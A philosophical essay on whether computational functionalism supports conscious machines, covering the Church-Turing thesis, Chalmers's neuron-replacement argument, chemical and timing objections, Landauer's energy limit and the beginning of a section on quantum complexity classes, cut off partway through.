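# Physical limits on computation and the functionalist view of mind: quantum hardware, hard problems and Penrose's non-computable physics

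## Functionalism and what hardware must do to realise a function

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role, whatever material fills that role. Many functionalists conclude that a suitably organised silicon machine could have a mind, which philosophers call substrate independence. That conclusion depends on physics as well as on a view of minds, because some material has to fill the role and perhaps few materials can. Some possible limits concern speed, energy and chemistry. Others come from quantum mechanics, which seems to let certain machines solve problems that would take ordinary computers impossibly long. The most radical proposal, from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, is that consciousness depends on physical events in the brain that no computer could reproduce.

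Pain is the usual example of a causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simplified account in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres plays this role in humans. If a different state played it in a Martian with a silicon body, the Martian would also be in pain on this account. The idea that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state is called multiple realisability. The older identity theory, on which each type of mental state is a type of neural state, seems to imply that a creature whose brain is unlike ours cannot be in pain.

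Functionalists also disagree with behaviourists, who equated pain with a disposition to behave in certain ways. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show or admit it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that behaviourism leaves out the state inside a super-Spartan that still registers the damage and causes a wish for it to stop. A functionalist's definition of pain therefore has to mention other internal states, not just stimuli and behaviour.

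Putnam's early version of functionalism identified mental states with the states in a machine table, a finite list of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state T and produces output O". This was a first statement of computational functionalism, the narrower view that the causal roles that matter for mind are computational. One can accept functionalism and reject the narrower view. As Chandaria and colleagues point out, a biological functionalist may hold that the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and bodily regulation, and that nothing that merely processes data has a state with that role.

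### Three meanings of "function"

The word "function" covers at least three different things in these debates, and they make very different demands on hardware.

In mathematics a function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Sorting, for example, maps each jumbled list to an ordered one, but the mapping doesn't specify how to do the sorting. An algorithm is a particular method of doing it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, and merge sort, which sorts short pieces and then combines them. Both compute the same mapping by different steps. Causal organisation is the pattern of what affects what among the physical parts of a system, and two machines can differ in it even when an abstract description of their calculations is the same. *The Church-Turing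 Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) illustrates this difference with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which every cell switches on or off at the same moment, according to the state of its neighbours. A machine that changes one symbol at a time can simulate the grid but cannot duplicate it, because the machine cannot make all the changes at once.

Computational functionalists also mean different things by "computational". Campero and colleagues trace one reading, on which the mapping matters, to Alan Turing, and another, on which the algorithm matters, to David Chalmers, Gualtiero Piccinini and others. The pain example points to a still lower level, causal organisation, because its definition concerns the state that injury causes and what that state causes in turn.

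On any reading, a physical system must do something definite to run a given algorithm. Putnam later argued that this condition is empty, because if we may pair physical states with computational states however we like, any object that passes through enough states can count as running any program. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, presents this argument alongside Chalmers's reply that the system must also be able to respond correctly to inputs it did not receive. A rock warming in the sun passes through states that we could label as the steps of a sorting program, but it would have warmed in the same way if the list had been different. The reply seems right, and it makes a function harder to realise, because the hardware must have the dispositions that correspond to every row of the machine table, including rows that no actual input uses.

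Multiple realisability allows a function to be realised in different materials, but not in just any material. Chandaria and colleagues compare the mind to a heart, which can be made of muscle, plastic or titanium as long as it pumps blood. That requirement rules out a material such as smoke.

### What a computer cannot compute

In 1936 Turing described an idealised machine with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes symbols one square at a time. A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its value for every input in finitely many steps. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine on its tape. An ordinary computer has the same logical plan, except that its memory is finite.

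Most functions on the whole numbers are not computable, because there are more functions than programs. One can list all possible programs in order, but Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century shows that no such list could include all the functions.

The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It is often attributed to Turing, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) the logician Martin Davis first formulated it, in the early 1950s. To prove that no program solves it, suppose that a program H does. Given the text of a program P and an input x, H always stops, and it prints "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if P does not. Another program, D, could then use H as a component. D takes the text of any program P, uses H to find out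 whether P halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite: if H prints "yes", D loops for ever, and if H prints "no", D stops. If D stops when run on its own text, H must have printed "no", and if D runs for ever, H must have printed "yes". Both answers are wrong, so H cannot exist.

This result rules out only a single method that works for every case. Any finite part of the halting function is computable, because a program could contain a table of the right answers, even if nobody knows how to work them out. A finite record of correct answers from a person or machine therefore cannot by itself establish that a non-computable process produced them.

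The proof rules out only a Turing machine that decides halting for all Turing machines, so the result is not a law of physics either. A machine that performed its first step in one unit of time, and each later step in half the time of the one before, would complete infinitely many steps in two units. It could write "0", simulate the program in question, and change the "0" to "1" if the simulation stopped. After two units, the symbol would show whether the program halts. Copeland and Shagrir review machines of this sort and report that nobody has shown any to be physically realistic, though they think one design comes close. In that design, an observer travels into a rotating black hole while a computer on Earth, whose clock runs ever faster relative to the observer's, works through an endless calculation.

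### The Church–Turing thesis and the brain

Turing and the logician Alonzo Church were interested in what a human clerk could calculate by rote. They called a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result in finitely many steps, and requires only paper and pencil, with no insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function for which there is an effective method. Almost all logicians accept it, partly because several definitions of computability that looked very different turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The thesis is about calculation, and it applies to brains only when they carry out an effective method.

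The physical Church–Turing thesis is a different claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. The physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. Whether it is true depends on the laws of nature. Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of differing strength and conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of them holds. They know of no evidence that even the strongest fails in the actual universe, only of theoretical models in which it does. In one of these models, which Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published in 1981, a system starts in a computable state and obeys the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, yet its later behaviour is not computable. It is still an open question whether a physical system could ever be in the required starting state.

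Copeland and Shagrir also discuss a 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt and two colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every one of a family of idealised materials, whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy level and the next. A system can behave computably even when a question about it is undecidable, so the proof does not establish that the physics of these materials is non-computable. It may still be possible to simulate each material step by step. Copeland and Shagrir compare the case with the universal Turing machine, whose every move is computable although no algorithm can decide, for every input, whether it will ever halt.

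Many writers have nevertheless drawn a conclusion about brains from the thesis about clerks. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in calling this step the Church–Turing fallacy. These writers argue that the brain is a mechanism and that Turing machines can compute whatever is computable, so the mind is a computation, or at least a Turing machine can simulate it. One of Piccinini's examples comes from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed input–output function". But the halting function is rule-governed, and no digital computer can compute it. The argument lacks a reason to think that the brain's operations are effective in Turing's sense.

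On Piccinini's account, the physical thesis does not supply the reason. He separates a modest version from a bold one. The modest version says that any physical system that computes can compute only what a Turing machine can. He finds this plausible for brains, since there is little reason to think that neurons have access to exotic spacetimes, but it leaves open whether the brain computes anything. The bold version extends the limit to every physical process, including those in brains. Taken strictly, it is false if nature contains genuine randomness, and it is hard even to state for quantities that vary continuously. Piccinini also objects that a true version would make the computational theory of mind trivial, because it would apply just as well to any other physical system. He considers whether neural computations explain our mental capacities an empirical question that no theorem about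 Turing machines can settle.

Piccinini is right about explanation, but triviality matters little to the question of whether silicon could have a mind. If a computer can simulate a brain, it does not matter that it can also simulate a stomach. Randomness is not much of an obstacle either, because a machine with its own source of chance could follow the same probabilities, and an artificial brain would not need to make the same random choices as the original. The physical thesis is therefore more useful to someone who believes in machine minds than his discussion suggests, although it supports only the claim that a computer could simulate a brain.

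### Some quantum vocabulary

Much of the physics in dispute is quantum mechanics. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as the two directions of an electron's spin, that can also be in a superposition of them. Physicists write this as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β are the "amplitudes" of the two alternatives. Amplitudes can be negative (or complex), so two routes to the same result may cancel each other out or reinforce each other. This interference is how experimenters distinguish a superposition from ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing whether a coin under a cup shows heads or tails.

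Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and leaves the qubit in the state corresponding to the result. This rule predicts experimental results extremely well, but physicists still disagree about what happens when a measurement turns several alternatives into one result. Penrose's theory is partly an answer to that question.

Two or more systems are entangled when we cannot describe their joint state by giving each system a state of its own. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, measuring either qubit gives 0 or 1 at random, but the two results always agree. A general state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes to write down, so each added qubit doubles the length of the description.

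Decoherence occurs when a system in superposition becomes entangled with its surroundings. If an air molecule bounces off an object differently depending on where the object is, the molecule then carries information about the object's position, and interference between the positions can no longer be observed in the object alone. This happens whether or not an observer is present. The superposition still exists, but it has spread into a larger system that nobody can keep track of. Decoherence therefore explains why interference isn't visible in warm environments full of particles, but it does not by itself select one outcome.

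None of this makes quantum mechanics non-computable. A Turing machine can calculate, to any desired precision, how the amplitudes of a finite set of qubits change and how probable each measurement result is, although the calculation may take far too long.

### The three claims behind computational functionalism

Chandaria and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for computational functionalism to support substrate independence. The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle. Simulating them must be tractable, meaning that physically buildable hardware could do it with an acceptable amount of time and memory. The simulation must also preserve whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. A thought experiment shows how each condition could fail without any independent problem with the other two. In it, surgeons remove the network of cells whose activity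 plays the role of pain in a patient and connect a digital computer to the nerves in its place.

Suppose that one group of the removed cells responded to its nth stimulus according to whether the nth Turing machine halts. Then no program would give the right response for every n, however fast the computer and however closely its design followed the layout of the tissue. Since no correct program exists, no fast one does either, but an artificial device that used the same unusual physics might still be quick and well organised. Penrose's proposal would put the brain in this position. So would a proposal that Chandaria and colleagues take from the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, who showed that idealised neural networks can compute non-computable functions if their connection strengths are exact real numbers, with infinitely many digits. Fitz doubts that infinite precision is physically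 realisable, and noise in living tissue is a strong reason to share that doubt.

Suppose instead that the cells' response depended on a general entangled state of 300 qubits. A correct program exists, but writing the state out directly takes 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms in which to store them. Some entangled states have much shorter descriptions, so entanglement alone does not guarantee this problem. If there is no shortcut, the surgeons' digital computer will never produce the answer, though a quantum computer might. This kind of failure would rule out one class of hardware but not all artificial hardware.

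In the last version, the cells are ordinary, the program is correct and the computer is fast, but the programmers have found a formula that computes the outgoing signals directly from the incoming ones. The patient still winces and complains when injured, but the device no longer has a state that injury causes and that in turn produces anxiety and the wish for relief. Someone who cares only about the input–output mapping will say that nothing is missing, but someone who defines pain by its causal role has to accept that the pain may well be gone.

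A program that imitates the old network cell by cell is a harder case. The philosopher John Searle's objection, which Fitz repeats, is that a simulation of the weather produces no rain. One of the functionalist's own examples, the heart, supports the objection, because a titanium pump can be a heart but a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. The functionalist can answer that rain has to be wet and a heart has to move blood, whereas the role of pain lies in its relations to injury, to other mental states and to movement. On this view, a computer attached to the patient's nerves may contain a state that stands in those relations. The strength of the answer depends on how much detail belongs to the role. If the role consists of signals passing between cells, the computer may well have it. If it includes the simultaneous action of many parts, or the effects of hormones on the rest of the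 body, a correct simulation could run at full speed and still leave it out.

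## The functionalist case and the objection from time, energy and chemistry

The standard argument for multiple realisability comes from Putnam's 1967 paper against the identity theory. As Polger and Shapiro (2023) reconstruct it in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, the argument starts from the premise that identity is a one-to-one relation, so one type of mental state can't be identical with several types of brain state. Mammals and molluscs have very different brains, but Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such different creatures share some psychological states. He concluded that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He took computers as his model, because the same word processor can run on machines with quite different electronics.

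Putnam set out the proposal in four conditions, none of which refer to neurons. Kleiner reprints them in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. First, every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives a probability for each possible next state. Second, the organism has at least one description of the right kind, meaning that its states have the organisation that pain requires. Third, it does not divide into parts that each have such a description, which prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single organism in pain. Fourth, each description of the right kind has a set of sensory inputs, and the organism is in pain exactly when it receives an input from that set.

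The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reports William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale's objection that the argument compares minds loosely but brains in detail. Human and octopus brains differ in detail, but presumably so do human and octopus pain. If we describe the two brains as loosely as we describe pain, they have a good deal in common. And even if an octopus does share our pain, it has living neurons, so the example does not show that a silicon system could share it too. To extend the argument to silicon, many functionalists rely on the idea that minds compute. Polger and Shapiro reply that being describable as a computation is not enough, since we can describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food without making the stomach a computer.

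### Deutsch's argument from universality

In his 1985 paper on the universal quantum computer, Deutsch proposed his version of the physical Church–Turing thesis. It states, as a principle of physics, that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine cannot do this, because it works in discrete steps and can only approximate a quantity that varies continuously. Deutsch therefore described a universal machine that works on qubits and argued that it could satisfy the principle. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, some program would make such a machine respond to every input as the brain would, with the same probabilities. Deutsch later used this reasoning to argue that artificial minds must be possible.

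The chemistry of neurons is no obstacle, since chemistry is physics and the simulation can include it. But the principle guarantees only that a program exists, not that anyone would have the resources to run it or that running it would produce a mind. Chalmers tries to show that a system simulating a mind would also have one.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. A description of a functional organisation includes the system's components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states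 of all the components. It also includes how the outputs depend on the components' states, and it must be detailed enough to fix how the system is disposed to behave. Chalmers thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

Chalmers begins by supposing that the principle is false. Then there could be a silicon system, Robot, with the same organisation as him but no experience. He imagines surgeons turning him into a copy of Robot through a series of operations. They first replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job. Converters on the chip's surface turn incoming electrical signals and ions into digital form, the chip calculates the response, and other converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron and remove the converters between the two chips, which can exchange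 digital signals directly. They continue until no neurons are left. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also play a part in the processing, the surgeons replace those too.

Each chip does what its neuron did, so behaviour never changes. Suppose the patient is admiring the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game. He goes on admiring them aloud after every operation, although by hypothesis he experiences nothing by the end. Either his experience disappears all at once, when a single chip goes in, or it fades. A sudden disappearance would mean that replacing one cell, or even a few molecules within it, could switch off a whole field of experience, and Chalmers knows of no fundamental law with such a jump. If experience fades, somewhere along the series there is a person, Joe, who sees a washed-out pink and sincerely reports bright red. Joe is healthy and reasons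 as well as ever, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it and concludes that Robot is conscious.

John Searle describes the middle of the series differently. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient couldn't form this new belief, because the remaining neurons work just as they did before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. Such a patient could exist only if beliefs could change while the processing stayed the same.

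A second thought experiment concerns the kind of experience the silicon system has. Suppose Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Then somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in a person's head as a backup, with a switch. Flipping the switch would make the person's experience jump between, say, red and blue, yet he would notice nothing even while paying full attention. Chalmers considers this even less believable than fading. He offers both cases as plausibility arguments, and claims only that the laws of nature connect organisation with experience, not that the two are identical.

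The replacement argument depends on the assumption, needed for even the first chip, that a part made of other material can do everything that matters in what the neuron did. Chalmers sees no reason why a prosthetic neuron should be impossible in principle, and mentions that we already have prosthetic arms and legs. He adds that his principle would survive even if silicon could not do a neuron's job, because it applies only to systems that share the same organisation. As Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar cells could realise the organisation that consciousness requires. Anyone who wants to argue from Chalmers's principle to conscious silicon therefore has to show separately that the replacement part can exist.

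### Cao's objection from chemistry

Cao does not dispute the principle but denies that we can assume a chip could replace a neuron. A chip can certainly add up inputs and either fire or not, as a neuron does in the simplest picture, but neuroscientists have found many other ways in which brain cells affect one another. Neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to other cells without passing through a synapse (the junction across which one neuron signals to another). Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. A neuron also changes internally as it works, and Cao counts these changes as part of its output because they alter how it will respond to the same input later. It also isn't clear that the neuron is always the right unit to replace, because some of its branches, or dendrites, can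 produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter nearby and rarely if ever affect the cell body.

Several of these processes use the same substances that keep the cell alive. ATP, the molecule that supplies energy within cells, also carries signals between them. Its breakdown product, adenosine, inhibits neural firing and makes us sleepy as it accumulates, and caffeine works mainly by blocking adenosine receptors. A chip runs on electricity, but to replace a neuron fully it would still have to take up, release and respond to both substances in the right amounts and places. Each further function of this kind reduces the range of materials that could do the whole job. In Cao's example, a brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but plausibly no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green functional duplicate may be physically impossible.

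Cao's argument is most convincing for the early operations in Chalmers's series, when a chip sits among living cells that need adenosine. Once a whole region is silicon, a number that stands for the adenosine level could affect the chips as the molecule affected the neurons. So the chemical obstacle might prevent the gradual replacement that leads to Robot without making Robot itself impossible. The number would still have to rise and fall at the right times, and the real level depends on metabolism, blood flow and diffusion through the tissue. The chips can easily calculate rough averages, but if those aren't good enough, the designers will have to simulate a great deal of chemistry, and the objection will then be about time and energy rather than materials.

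Engineers have already built devices that do part of a neuron's job. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas's 1991 circuit, which responds to an injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex. In 2020 Scott Keene and colleagues connected an artificial device directly to living cells that release dopamine, and the dopamine changed the strength of the connection, as it can at a natural synapse. Large systems now under construction have up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has. These devices match neurons in a few chosen respects. The same paper quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that a perfect input–output equivalent of a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate of it, and that this takes us well beyond Chalmers's electronics. The paper responds by defining duplication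 relative to a scientific model. A device duplicates a neuron, according to a given model, if it has the measurable properties the model mentions and works by the causal processes the model describes. Mahowald and Douglas's circuit may come close on a model that covers only electrical behaviour, but it fails on one that includes adenosine.

### Metabolism and the behaviour of the whole system

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of living matter. Metabolism takes place in water at the nanometre scale, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. Cells work by biasing this random motion so that, on average, it goes in useful directions. An animal's information processing is part of the same activity. The animal senses and responds to keep itself going, and its processing changes through use,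 whereas engineers build computers to change as little as possible from running.

Godfrey-Smith thinks a machine can really perceive, learn and remember, if we use these words for roughly described abilities. But it lacks the finer functional properties of a living system, and he thinks the character of our experience depends on some of those. This makes his position a kind of functionalism, and it gives him an answer to the replacement argument. Chips and neurons will not respond with identical timing or identical variation from one occasion to the next, so the patient's behaviour must change, at some level of detail, as the operations go on. Nobody could switch seamlessly between the natural and the artificial circuit either. Since function has changed, Joe's experience may have changed with it, and the principle of invariance gives no reason to think otherwise.

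In *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith puts more weight on the large-scale dynamics of brains, such as the electrical rhythms that spread across whole regions. A computer can calculate the course of such a rhythm without having one itself. If the rhythms affect the mind only by altering when neurons fire, a simulation can include that effect, as it can include adenosine. If the physical rhythm itself is part of the function, a conventional computer will lack it no matter how accurate its program is, although some other artificial device might have it.

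Chalmers points out that the molecules in our neurons move, change and get replaced all the time. If any difference in fine detail could alter experience, our experiences might be shifting constantly without our noticing. A functionalist therefore need only require that a chip stay within a healthy neuron's normal range of variation. Godfrey-Smith can correctly reply that removing metabolism altogether is a much larger and more systematic change than ordinary variation. But no one has yet shown that this change matters to experience, and he claims only that we have no reason to attribute experience like ours to the machine.

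In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described mortal computation, in which a device learns to exploit the unknown quirks of its own circuits, so the settings it learns are useless on any other device. Kleiner argues that consciousness, if it is a computation at all, must be of this mortal kind and cannot be a program. Kleiner's reason is that anything that realises a program must be able to carry out the basic operations of the computer the program was written for, and some conscious animals cannot. The argument seems to fail because a fixed circuit can sort a list even if it can't run any other program. It needs only the operations used in sorting, and an animal likewise needs only those used in its own processing. Kleiner also allows that ordinary computation might be able to realise the mortal kind. Hinton's idea does suggest that copying a brain's connection strengths into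 a chip could fail, because they may suit only the cells that learned them, but that would not stop the chip from learning its own settings.

### Time

A replacement neuron has to deliver its signals when the rest of the brain needs them. The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie and Colin Klein argue that correct timing can be part of a computing task. For example, a car's airbag controller that detects a crash one second after the impact has failed at its task, so an account of its success must include timing as well as inputs, outputs and steps. Cao says the same about minds, because many psychological states have the functions they do only if the organism responds quickly enough and in step with its surroundings. This fits poorly with the usual mathematical definition of an algorithm, which lists steps but no durations. Campero and colleagues judge that a timing requirement violates the letter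 of computational functionalism but arguably not its spirit.

Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a chip has ample time to run a simple model of a neuron, but not necessarily a detailed one. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a massive amount of computation, and a neuron contains enormous numbers of proteins. If an accurate chip had to simulate each protein individually, it would produce every spike far too late.

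Functionalists can reply that a simulation can run slowly without changing the relative timing of the events within it. If a computer simulates a whole brain together with its body and surroundings, and takes a year over each simulated second, a simulated driver's airbag still inflates before her head reaches the wheel. Chalmers does not see slowness as a problem either. He extends his argument to a version in which one tiny person does the work of all the neurons by updating written records, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if a change of speed altered experience when none of the other changes could.

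The reply answers Ritchie and Klein's point for a closed simulation, because the deadlines slow down with everything else, but it does not help the surgeons, whose chips must keep up with a living body. It also weakens the link with the replacement argument. Chalmers suggests comparing a slow system with a slowed-down version of the original, but there is no obvious way to slow a living brain evenly, since cooling it would slow some chemical reactions more than others. The case for experience in a very slow simulation therefore depends less on replacement and more on the general idea that only relative timing matters, which is plausible but much harder to test.

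### Energy and Landauer's limit

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that defenders of substrate independence have ignored energy. A Turing machine has no power source, but every real system that processes information needs one, and the energy it uses depends on what it is made of. He infers that information processing depends on the system's material. He also doubts that surgeons could replace neurons with chips that have quite different energy needs. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* quotes a 2022 passage in which Thagard allows that some future simulations might be conscious, but thinks it equally plausible that they will not be, just as simulated ocean waves are not wet.

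The argument proves less than Thagard wants. The material of a lamp affects how much power it uses, but lamps of many materials give light. Differences in energy use would rule out a material only if they made the function unachievable, so the argument depends on how large those differences are. Energy could also be essential if competing for it is part of how brains think. *questioning computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses Daniel Dennett's suggestion that intelligence may require neurons that compete for their own supplies. Its author first responded that programmers can simulate competition in software, as they have done for decades in genetic algorithms. That answers Dennett if only the effects of competition on the network matter, but not if the neurons must really be at risk of starving.

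Physics does set a minimum energy for one step in computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. The number of possible states of the memory has halved, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must make up for this by gaining at least as much entropy. The least heat that does so is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

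1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. If it used all of that to erase bits at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, it could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The brain is far less efficient than that. Even if 10¹⁵ signals cross its synapses each second, which is a generous round figure, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, some seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Landauer's limit would therefore allow an artificial brain to run on 20 watts if it could do the brain's work with fewer than 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

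The power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation includes. A brain contains more than 10²⁵ water molecules. If a simulation had to follow a trillion collisions a second for each molecule and erased only one bit per collision, it would erase 10³⁷ bits a second. At body temperature, that takes at least 3 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a thousand times the power humanity uses. These assumptions are crude, but even with large corrections, copying the brain's molecules would take far more power than copying its signals.

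Landauer's limit is only a minimum, and actual computers use far more energy. Thagard cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that a neural network the size of a human brain would need about half a gigawatt on conventional machines, 25 million times what the brain uses. Chips modelled on neurons do much better. The limit also applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer, in which each state determines the one before it, could in principle avoid most of this minimum energy use, but nobody has built one that does so at a useful scale. Counting erased bits also cannot establish whether a particular material can do what a neuron does.

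Functionalists can say that all this is a practical barrier, not an impossibility. Campero and colleagues distinguish objections that the right structure would be hard to realise in a digital system from objections that it would be impossible. Half a gigawatt is plainly an engineering problem, and engineers may solve it. The molecular simulation is a less clear case. No law forbids it outright, but Cao argues that enough orders of magnitude can make a simulation physically impossible in the time and space available. Calling the barrier practical preserves the claim that a silicon mind is possible in principle, but gives little support to the expectation that one will be built.

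### Would coarser functions be enough?

A functionalist can avoid most of these problems by denying that the details matter. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes furthest. He divides the brain into an operational surface, made up of the neurons that exchange signals directly with the body, and the wiring in between. In his view, systems that relate inputs to outputs in the same way at that surface have the same mental properties, whatever is inside. His test case is a computer that replaces a brain and looks up every response in an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row pairs a possible pattern of sensory signals with a motor response and the number of the sheet to open next. Most functionalists say this machine has no mind, but views like Pelczar's imply that it has one just like ours.

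If Pelczar is right, Cao's chemistry matters only through its effect on the signals that leave the brain. But the spreadsheets contain only a long list of what the body should do next, with no state that plays the role of pain, so his view gives up what most functionalists thought separated them from behaviourists. A more moderate functionalist can keep states for pain, anxiety and desire, with the right causal relations between them, and still leave out the proteins. This seems a better reply, because nothing in the ordinary description of pain refers to molecules. But that description may be too crude to distinguish one kind of pain from another, or to explain why adenosine affects how alert we feel.

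Cao leaves some room for coarser functions. Her doubts concern the whole range of states and processes in an ordinary mind. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, and she mentions artificial networks that imitate particular human and animal abilities quite well. Their success does not show whether a machine could have the rest of a mental life.

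### What neurons could tell us

Experiments could narrow down the level of detail that a copy needs. One could start with a model that includes only firing times and synapse strengths, record many neurons in a behaving animal, and see how well the model predicts what they do next. Because a real neuron doesn't respond identically twice, a good model would predict its later responses about as well as its earlier responses do. If adding the local concentration of adenosine improves the predictions, the copy should include it. How finely the copy must track adenosine matters just as much. Storing one average value for each small region would take almost no extra power on a chip, but if the predictions kept improving until the model tracked individual molecules, the copy would run into the power requirements worked out above.

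These experiments have to be done in living animals and over long periods. Cao warns that neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors, and that slices of brain tissue tend to oscillate in ways that intact brains rarely do. She accepts that a neuron's capacity to change itself may not matter much over a few hundred milliseconds, but it will matter over weeks, because learning depends on it. A chip that passed every test in an afternoon could therefore be a poor replacement a month later.

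Interventions would help separate details that matter to the whole from those that matter only to a single cell. Suppose researchers disturb the timing of a chemical signal without changing its average level. If the activity of large groups of neurons and the animal's behaviour both stay the same, the timing is probably not part of the function. Cao quotes Chirimuuta's comparison of the patterns that matter to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air in it changes. Cao doubts that such patterns will be independent of the material, but agrees that they would be worth finding.

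Neuroscientific evidence already makes it unlikely that a brain is just a network of cells that fire or stay silent. There is much less evidence that a copy must reproduce individual molecules, and people keep their memories and habits while their neurons continually replace proteins, which counts against it. Many levels of detail lie between these extremes, and the simpler copies look buildable. Even a complete answer to how much detail a copy needs would cover only the details that affect neural activity and behaviour. It would not persuade someone who thinks, like Ned Block and Anil Seth, that biology itself may matter to consciousness.

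## What entanglement and quantum speed-ups make possible

Better engineering can reduce the time and energy a computation takes. But some problems that a large quantum computer could solve in days seem likely to remain impractical for ordinary computers, even with realistic improvements. If kinds of hardware can differ this much in what they can do, they might also differ in which minds they can support. How plausible this idea is depends on how good the evidence for the difference is and on what quantum computers do better.

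### P, NP and BQP

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input. A number with 2,048 binary digits takes up 256 bytes, but a program that looked for its factors by trying every number up to its square root could need about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

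P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a number is prime. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), it was in doubt whether this problem belonged to P until 2002, when three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur found a fast method that always works.

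NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. In 3-SAT, the input is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. A computer can quickly translate any other NP problem into 3-SAT, so a fast method for 3-SAT would be a fast method for all of NP. NP problems with this property are called "NP-complete".

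BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, giving the right answer for each input with a probability of at least 2/3. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as we like. Factoring belongs to BQP when phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" We can find a factor by repeating the question with different values of k.

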